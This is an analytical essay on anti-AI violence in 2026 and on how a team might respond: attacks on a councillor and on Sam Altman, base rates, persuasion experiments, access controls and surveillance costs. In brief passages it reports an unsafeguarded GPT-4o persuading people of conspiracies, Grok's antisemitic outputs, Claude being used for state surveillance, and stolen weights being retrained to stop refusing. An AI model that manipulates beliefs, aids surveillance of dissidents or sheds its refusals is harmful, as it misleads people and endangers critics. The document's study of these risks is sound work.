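### The attacks of April 2026

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son were inside. Neither was hurt. The attacker left a note that read "No data centers". Gibson had backed a data centre in his district, and five days earlier a city commission had voted 6–2 to rezone land for it (Broadband Breakfast, *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis*, 2026).

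Sources disagree about the date of the shooting and the number of shots. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) puts the shooting three days before the attack on Sam Altman's home, which would make it 7 April, but Gibson's account and the reports from that day all point to 6 April. Most outlets report about 13 shots, while Gibson counted at least 15, according to WIBC's *Councilman Speaks After Shots Are Fired at His Home*.

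Much less is known about the motive. The police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" in a statement to Fox News (*Indianapolis official's home attacked after vote in favor of controversial data center*, 2026), but Wu notes in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician who found 'No data centers'* that they gave no details of a suspect or a motive. The New Republic reported in the following weeks that the police had arrested nobody. The note and the timing make anger about the data centre by far the most likely motive. They don't show whether the attacker lived nearby, had ever joined a protest, or cared about AI at all, since people can also oppose data centres because of noise, water or electricity bills.

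The attack on Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, left far more evidence. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Villalobos (2026), sets out the allegations without naming Altman or OpenAI. At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, a 20-year-old from Texas threw a lit bottle of fuel at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff said he told them he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices, kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document on him.

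In the first part of the document, called "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that someone who urges others to kill "must lead by example". He listed names and addresses that appeared to belong to AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. According to Villalobos, the man also seems to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day.

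If the document is his, it is strong evidence that he wanted to kill Altman because of AI. But these are allegations in an affidavit, which includes only the facts an agent needs to justify an arrest. The man has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. His lawyer calls the case "a property crime at best" and says he was having an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). The district attorney says the evidence shows an intent to murder.

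Officials were also more careful about calling the attack terrorism than some coverage suggests. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2026), the US attorney said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. Bloomberg Government reported that he was already doing so.

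### The lawful opposition

The Annenberg survey found that 61% of American adults oppose new data centres in their area, which would be almost 160 million people. If ten of them carried out violent attacks, that would be one in 16 million.

Indianapolis is an example of what most of the others do. For months before the shooting, residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood that had already suffered industrial pollution, protested against the project and packed public meetings. After they lost the rezoning vote, organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and other councillors to expect a fight at the next election, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

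In July the commission rejected calls for a temporary ban on data centres (WIBC, *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward*, 2026). In August the full council voted 23–1 for a temporary ban, to cheers from the public seats (McDaniel, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*, 2026), though the vote was not the final step. It would be absurd to credit the gunman with that result or to blame the shooting on the people who cheered the vote. A planner who counted everyone at those meetings as a possible attacker would be wrong about almost all of them.

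### What moves people to attack

Commentators have offered at least four explanations for the violence. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, blames apocalyptic warnings about AI, many of them from the heads of AI companies. She argues that people who expect the end of the world will take more risks and may feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. She compares this with the Islamic State's use of prophecy.

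The Altman case fits her account. Before the attack, the accused said on a podcast that AI would probably end humanity, and he allegedly wrote about extinction in his document. But fear of extinction can't be enough to make someone violent. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. In September 2026, 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, which would be about 44 million adults. If the belief often led to violence, there would be far more attacks than anyone has reported.

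A warning could be true even if it contributed to an attack. Abrams accepts this up to a point, because she wants AI leaders to stay open about the risks while avoiding "doomerism". Her advice is harder to follow for someone who has soberly concluded from the evidence that extinction is a serious possibility.

The New Republic blames the industry's wider message. Its executives have told people for years that AI may kill them or take their jobs, while asking for hundreds of billions of dollars to build it. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports a related argument that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. In a Gallup survey of young Americans that The New Republic cites, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 22% to 31%. That is evidence of the public mood, but nobody has shown that this mood moved either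 attacker. This explanation and Abrams's also rely on many of the same statements by the same executives, so a single suspect's case can't show which part of the message mattered.

Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, puts more weight on grievances that officials ignore. She draws on the political violence scholar Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who thinks AI creates grievances about jobs, power and people's social lives. He believes these grievances are more dangerous because it is hard to say who is responsible for harm from AI, and because the technology changes faster than governments can respond.

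This fits Indianapolis better than fear of extinction does, since the shooting came days after residents lost a vote. But opponents of data centres weren't powerless in Indiana. A campaigner cited by Broadband Breakfast says more than a dozen projects there had lost their rezoning petitions after local resistance. The residents of one neighbourhood may still have felt ignored, and so may the attacker, but without a suspect that is guesswork.

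The defence in the Altman case attributes the attack to a personal crisis. The accused man's lawyer says he has a history of autism and mental illness and was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. In July the court heard that he has a diagnosis that would qualify him for diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers weren't then seeking it, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears* (2026). Defence lawyers have a reason to stress illness, just as prosecutors have a reason to stress intent. Most people with psychosis, like most believers, never attack anyone, so neither illness nor belief is enough to explain the attack.

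The two sides in court are partly answering different questions. An illness may help explain why this man acted when millions of people with the same fears did not, and his beliefs about AI may explain why he chose Altman. In the formula, a crisis raises one person's rate of action, and public argument affects how many people have a particular target in mind. If that is right, he might have targeted someone else or harmed nobody had the rhetoric been quieter, but we can't tell which from one case.

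### How mainstreaming could change the rate

So far, the share of believers who act has mostly stayed fixed as support grew. It could also rise, because people who hold a violent view gain advantages when it becomes popular.

Approval is the easiest form of support to get. The New Republic reports that people on social media seemed to revel in both April attacks. Nobody knows how many of them meant it, but someone considering an attack reads their comments and doesn't hear from everyone who was horrified. PsyPost reports that researchers also worry that widespread endorsement could make violence more likely, even if the people who endorse it don't take part.

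Prominent people can signal approval of violence without calling for it. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Influencers Indirectly Mobilize Action and Legitimate Violence* describes an analysis of 230 messages and videos on the far-right activist Tommy Robinson's Telegram channel during the British riots of August 2024. Robinson presented the protesters as "the people" and their opponents as a threat to them. A close reading of one channel can show how such messages work, but not how many rioters would have stayed home without them.

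Popularity also helps with recruiting. Prosecutors say the man accused of attacking Altman asked others to join his movement, though the complaint names no accomplice. If ten times as many people supported such attacks, the same appeal might have reached someone with money or useful skills. Money could pay for travel, equipment and lawyers. Protection could come from a neighbour who doesn't call the police, a juror who won't convict, or eventually a politician who offers pardons. Protection would let one person attack repeatedly, so the team would have to multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one carries out. Neither April case shows any sign of organised money or protection.

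All of this applies when support for violence becomes mainstream. Mainstream opposition to AI could have the opposite effect, because angry people would then have a good chance of winning lawfully, and something to lose if an ally shot at someone. Indianapolis may turn out to be an example.

### What a handful of incidents can show

In June 2026 Abrams wrote that anti-technology violence was accelerating. Her essay also cites a plot, which the FBI says it disrupted, to attack a fight event outside the White House with explosive drones. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* describes two more cases, citing *The Guardian*. The cases have much less in common than the word "trend" suggests.

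| Case in 2026 | Reported connection with AI or technology |
|---|---|
| Shooting at Gibson's home, April | A note against data centres |
| Attack on Altman's home and OpenAI, April | A document about AI and extinction, and a list of AI executives |
| Shooting at a San Diego mosque, May | Attackers who called themselves ecofascists and cited "AI slop" among their motives |
| Plot against the White House event | One suspect's contact with a group that worried about data centres' water use, among other grievances |
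| Arrest of an Italian influencer | An alleged plan for anti-technology attacks inspired by Kaczynski |

Strictly counting only attacks on AI companies and their staff would leave one case. Adding attacks over data centres makes it two, and a loose rule makes it five. The mosque attackers targeted Muslims, so it would be strange to treat their complaint about AI-made content as the main cause. Claims of responsibility need the same care. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* describes a Latin American eco-extremist group, ITS, that falsely claimed several murders in the United States.

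Small counts also vary a lot by chance. Suppose there had been one attack in 2025 and three in 2026. If the underlying risk hadn't changed, each of the four would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and the chance of three or more falling in 2026 would be 31%. The corresponding chance would fall to 3% only with a larger jump, such as from no attacks to five. Three attacks in a year are compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 9 a year.

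The timing of the April attacks is more suggestive. Two attacks on random days in a year would fall within four days of each other 2 to 3% of the time. One may have prompted the other, or the same news may have affected both attackers. But people notice clusters like this because they are striking, and nothing in the complaint connects the accused man with Indianapolis.

Lubrano (2025) argued, almost a year before the April attacks, that opposition to technology could become a major driver of political violence "in the near future". That forecast deserves more credit than an explanation made afterwards, although "could" and "in the near future" are so vague that it would have been hard to prove wrong. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, stresses that such violence has existed for decades, which makes it harder to say how much of the recent activity is new.

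*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, November 2026) distinguishes ideologies whose whole aim is to destroy technology, or AI in particular, from older extremist movements that adopt anti-technology themes. It argues from selected examples that such content may create a path to violence or let existing extremist groups exploit people's grievances.

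Selected examples can show that the material exists and what it is like, but not how much of it there is, how many people see it, or whether anyone acts differently afterwards, because an author who looks for such posts will find some in any year. The analysis also cites a study that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults, which is again a link between two opinions.

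The warnings are also less independent than they look. Abrams wrote the GNET analysis and both essays that blame rhetoric and ignored grievances, and she is the expert quoted in AlterNet's summary. The GNET analysis draws on Lubrano's work. The warnings may well be right, but the team shouldn't count each article as separate evidence.

Opinion polls don't establish how many believers would act either. *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, lists a preprint that found less support for political violence in mid-2026, shortly after the April attacks.

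A better test of the trend would apply a fixed rule about which incidents count to several past years, and would count foiled plots separately. It would also need to adjust for the number of targets. If attacks and disputed data centres both doubled, the average opponent might be no more violent than before.

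## Deciding whether to ignore, watch or respond

The team can now use the earlier steps to decide whether to ignore, watch or respond to each view. It needs to know how many people it would take to cause the harm, how many people hold the view, whether that number is growing, and what those people could do.

| Route to harm | Prevalence | Trend | Holders' power | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs many people | Rare | Flat or falling | Little | Ignore |
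| Needs many people | Rare | Rising or unknown | Little | Remeasure at a set interval |
| Needs many people | Common | Flat, falling or unknown | Little | Remeasure at a set interval |
| Needs many people | Common | Rising | Little | Respond to the view |
| Needs many people | Any | Any | Great | Respond to the view |
| One person or a small group is enough | Any | Any | Someone has the means or may soon get them | Block the capability |

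"Common" here means held by at least a few per cent of the population, after correcting for careless answers. A view's holders have great power if any of them runs, or is close to running, a government, an army or a leading AI company. If a view fits two rows, the team should do what both recommend. If nobody knows how common a view is, the team can decide whether to pay for a survey by estimating the value of the information it would provide.

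How often to survey a view depends on how fast the share of people who hold it could reach a level that would change the plan. If a view held by 4% of people grew as fast as the Nazi vote did between 1928 and 1930, doubling about every ten months, 16% would hold it after 20 months. A yearly survey would detect the rise before it reached 16%. Hardly any view grows that fast, so surveying once a year is a cautious default.

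### Three cases

Suppose a sect of 300 people wants parliament to make leaving its church punishable by death. The sect needs a majority of legislators, but no legislator supports it and it hasn't grown in ten years, so the team should ignore it. If it grew steadily, the team would have reason to start tracking its size. If a large party took up the demand, the team should respond to the view itself. If a member gave up on parliament and started looking for a weapon, the last row would apply.

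The second case is a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that tried to start a pandemic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* traces its motives to a mixture of Christian, Hindu, Buddhist and conspiratorial ideas, which few people outside the group can have shared. By the access formula, one capable person with such views can be enough, so the team should block access to the capability. A survey that found half as many sympathisers wouldn't change this. Solid evidence that even experts can't use the newest AI models to build a weapon that could start a pandemic would let the team wait and test again. If somebody released a model that could help anyone build one, blocking access to models would no longer work, and the team would have to rely on other barriers, such as controls on laboratory supplies.

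Some views are common, but their holders rarely act on them. For example, about a fifth of Americans in PRRI's polls agree that patriots may have to resort to violence to save the country, but almost none of them attack anyone. That share has been fairly stable since 2021, and the team should remeasure it every year. Two consecutive increases in polls with the same wording would justify a response, as would attacks increasing faster than the number of targets. A president's promise to pardon attackers would also justify one, even if the poll results hadn't changed.

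The wish to see enemies punished forever, which started the team's argument, fits two rows. It seems fairly common, and nobody knows whether it is becoming more or less so, so the team should have it measured again. One person with an AI that is obedient and powerful enough might also be able to carry it out, so developers should make sure their systems refuse. If interviews showed that nearly everyone drops the wish once they understand what they endorsed, the team could stop the surveys. It should still ask developers to build in the refusal, which takes little effort and guards against the few who meant it.

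### Changing minds

One way to respond to a view is to argue with the people who hold it. In the best-known recent experiment on this, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, summarised the theory, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Some participants, chosen at random, then had a three-round conversation in which the model tried to talk them out of the theory by answering their evidence. The rest discussed an unrelated topic with it. The conversations took about eight minutes.

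In the first study, belief fell by 21% among people who discussed their theory and by 1% among the rest, a difference of 16.8 points. In a second study, the difference was 12.3 points. When the researchers contacted the first study's participants again after ten days and after two months, they found no significant change in the effect. The effect also appeared for theories tied to strong political loyalties, such as claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

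The paper has since needed correcting. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error put stray rows into the public dataset. The journal *Science* was still evaluating their corrected results when it published this notice in 2026. In a corrected data archive from September 2026, Costello and colleagues count 2,044 believers in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still put the reduction at about 20%. The detailed figures above come from the original analysis, so some may change a little.

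Independent work is more reassuring than the researchers' own correction. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Other experiments varied the method. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports that the effect doesn't depend on whether people think they are talking to a machine or a person. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, a team that includes all three of the original researchers, extended the method to theories much closer to hatred of a group in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*.

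But most participants kept believing. The figures from the first study imply that average belief fell from roughly 82 to 65, and only 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint. Robbie Sutton, a psychologist quoted in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories*, thinks the needs that draw people to such theories remain, and compares the theories to junk food that leaves people hungry. Dolan (2026), in *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, reports that a meta-analysis of debunking studies covering about 28,000 people also found only modest reductions in belief.

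The effect was weaker for the people who would worry the team most. Among those who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points more than in the comparison group, though the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. People who distrusted AI or institutions also changed their beliefs less. Suppose a quarter of those who support violence against AI developers would drop that view after a conversation, and that each of these people is a tenth as likely to attack as each of the other supporters. Persuading all of them would cut the number of supporters by 25% but the expected number of attacks by only about 3%.

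A conspiracy theory is a claim about facts, so evidence can count against it. A chatbot might be able to show someone that the heads of AI companies have no secret plan to kill most of humanity. It is much less clear what evidence a chatbot could offer someone who knows the facts and wants the wicked to suffer forever, and the experiments don't test this.

The same tool can also strengthen belief in conspiracies. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. In one conversation reproduced in the paper, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards moved a hesitant person to near-certainty that aircraft secretly spray chemicals, and encouraged calls for collective action. For ethical reasons, the model later corrected its false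 claims in a second conversation with the participants it had misled, a step that a propagandist would leave out.

Ordinary chatbots may fall in between. In The Wall Street Journal's *How AI Talks People Out of Conspiracy Theories* (2026), Rand says that they mostly give good information but that developers also train them to please users, so it is unclear how often they will correct someone. He adds that whoever runs a chatbot could instruct it to be inaccurate. A team that wants to use AI to change minds therefore has to consider who controls it.

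Governments can also respond to the grievances behind a view. Abrams wants officials to take public concerns about AI seriously and notes that 14 states were considering pauses on new data centres in June 2026. She thinks such pauses might relieve some of the pressure that leads to violence. The idea is sensible, but no study has yet tested whether a pause prevents attacks. The concerns deserve an answer whether or not anyone is violent.

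Althaus and co-authors are cautious about deeper remedies too. They suggest voting systems that reward compromise, in which a party that calls all its rivals evil will struggle to find coalition partners. But they say none of their political proposals scores exceptionally well on importance, difficulty and neglect combined. They also doubt that anyone can do much at present about the despair and resentment that draw people to fanaticism.

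### Measures that work whoever the holder is

Governments and companies can block a capability without knowing who holds a view or why. The simplest way is to limit access. Governments can restrict exports of the advanced chips that developers need to train powerful AI, and companies can check who their customers are before letting them use a dangerous model. Althaus and co-authors compare chips with uranium, which governments have controlled since the 1940s, and point out that only nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is encouraging, but far more ordinary businesses want advanced chips than enriched uranium. Althaus and co-authors also acknowledge that export controls can raise tensions with China and encourage it to build its own chip industry.

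A government can also order a company to withdraw a model. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS that in June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to disable a new model over security concerns. Anthropic replied that the government had found only a narrow potential way around the model's safeguards, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that the company said it wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

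Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that argument, but it is a fair point about this kind of measure, because withdrawing a model also takes it away from everyone who used it harmlessly. Letting only vetted people use the dangerous abilities takes less away from the public, but the company has to know which abilities are dangerous before it releases them.

All of these limits fail if someone steals the model's weights, the numbers that a developer produces by training it. A thief could run the model on their own computers and retrain it to stop refusing. To protect the weights, a company can allow very few employees to copy them, watch for unusual transfers, and defend the machines that store them. Althaus and co-authors cite an analysis by the research organisation RAND, which found that AI companies aren't ready for the most capable attackers, such as well-prepared states. Insiders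 can also defeat strong security. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union while working on the Manhattan Project, despite its strict precautions.

Security against outsiders doesn't help if the person who wants to seize power already runs the company or the government. Researchers at Forethought therefore recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, even when the order comes from the leaders of the company or government. They also want auditors to check whether a developer has made a system secretly loyal to one person, and companies to publish the rules their systems follow.

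They also propose sharing access to powerful AI more widely, so that no small group has it alone. This conflicts with the first measure, because each new user is another person who might misuse the system. A reasonable compromise would be to give courts, legislatures and independent auditors access to abilities that could help someone take over a government, while withholding help with biological weapons from nearly everyone.

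The last measure is to train AI systems on fixed principles that no operator can override. The most useful principle against the danger that worries the team would forbid helping anyone deliberately inflict extreme suffering. Althaus and co-authors think a similar ban may be the most important part of any future constitution for a world with very advanced AI. This rule would stop a fanatic, a sadist or a person in a brief rage, and the developer could write it without a survey.

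Such rules protect people only if every leading developer adopts them and users can't get round them. Developers differ a good deal. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced racist and antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". Users also test the rules. Anthropic (2026) published a report on people who had misused its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, and WDBO, an American radio station, notes that someone had asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. A company can report only the misuse it detects, so these cases don't show how much it misses.

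None of these measures has been tested in randomised trials, as AI dialogue has, because a trial would require some AI companies to leave their models unprotected. The case for them rests on history and on reasoning about how an attack would work, so it is uncertain how much they reduce the danger. But the dialogue trials found only a modest change in belief, mostly among people who would never attack anyone. For a danger that one capable person could cause, the team should put its effort into access, security and refusals.

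### What responding costs

Police have already started watching opponents of data centres. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) describes a warning that analysts in Philadelphia sent to other police agencies in December 2025. They sent it through the national network of fusion centres, offices where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. The analysts thought violent extremists were probably interested in attacking data centres, but admitted they had no specific information about local plans to do so.

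Some of the analysts' material was worrying, such as users of an online forum discussing explosives and commenters on a Facebook post calling a proposed Amazon data centre a potential target. But the analysts also counted calls for boycotts and protests, and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills", among the signs of a growing threat. Many law-abiding people could show these signs, since a Gallup poll found that seven in ten Americans don't want a data centre nearby.

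The Philadelphia police replied that the centre respects lawful protest, and that its assessments are meant to alert people to possible threats without treating protected speech as criminal. The analysts didn't call protest a crime, but they did call it a warning sign, which gives officers a reason to watch people who complain about their electricity bills. Paul Hetznecker, a Philadelphia civil rights lawyer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the document was an attempt to "demonize community opposition". The newspaper also notes that police across the country have monitored social media for years, and that police in Philadelphia have openly discussed using it to prevent looting and gun violence.

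The shooting at Ron Gibson's home four months after the warning shows that the analysts were reasonable to expect violence, but their signs wouldn't have picked out the gunman. Suppose a million people criticise data centres online and ten of them will attack someone. If a screening method flags 90% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else, it will flag nine attackers and about 10,000 people who won't attack anyone. Police would have to investigate more than 1,100 people for each attacker they found. A real method based on complaints about bills would be much less accurate.

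Hetznecker also hopes that police attention won't discourage people from talking about how data centres affect their communities. This is only a fear so far, and the reporting on Philadelphia doesn't measure how many people have stopped speaking. If people are discouraged, the team's work will suffer too, because people who think the police are watching have more reason to lie in surveys. It could also weaken the lawful opposition that gives angry people a way to win without violence.

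Companies face a similar choice. Daniel Boguslaw reported in *The American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose the rapid development of AI. He cited a job advertisement for an intelligence specialist who would track threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". He also cited a podcast in which a security manager said the company had an hour's warning that a protest had been moved earlier, so it took an executive into a hotel by another entrance. Another member of the security staff said the aim was to become "proactive and predictive".

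Anthropic didn't answer Boguslaw's questions, but it had told *The Wall Street Journal* in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time" to catch escalation early. It has reasons to worry. According to records seen by the *Journal*, a man followed an employee into Anthropic's lobby on 15 April, five days after the attack on Sam Altman's home, and told a guard that one of the company's executives was going to be killed and that he needed to warn someone.

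Boguslaw's evidence supports a narrower criticism than his charge of "pre-crime" policing. An advertisement that lists activism alongside terrorism could lead the company's staff to treat them alike, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do. But his evidence doesn't show that the company reported anyone for lawful protest. Driving an executive around a protest doesn't restrict anyone's rights, and the one police report he describes in detail concerned a user who told Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". The man later said he was joking. Anthropic reported him but, citing its own policy, wouldn't show the police his messages, which made it harder for them to judge whether he meant the threat.

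AI also makes this kind of monitoring much cheaper. In the past, a government that wanted to watch every critic had to pay a huge staff. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that a Chinese religious affairs intelligence office replaced many teams of analysts with a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. In another case, the Chinese government used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to choose possible targets for questioning or closer surveillance. Rules on what an AI will do for any operator should therefore cover this use too, even when the operator says it is looking for extremists.

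Abrams recommends looking only for signs of violent intent. These could be a threat against a particular person or building, or an attempt to get weapons, but not protests, memes or complaints about bills. Police and companies would miss some attackers who give no warning. They would also miss most of these attackers with broader monitoring, because the useful signs would be hard to find among thousands of innocent ones.

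Monitoring also takes money and people from other work. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, which campaigns against police surveillance, puts spending on fusion centres at more than $400 million a year for all their work, of which AI can be only a small part. According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, a 2012 Senate investigation found that the centres "often produced irrelevant, useless or inappropriate intelligence".

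If one member of a team of five spent all their time reading activists' posts, the team would lose a fifth of its capacity. Reviewing existing polls once a year might take a week. The team already plans to work on stolen models and coups, so its main new task would be asking developers to test whether their systems refuse to help anyone inflict extreme suffering. That task might take a month or two.
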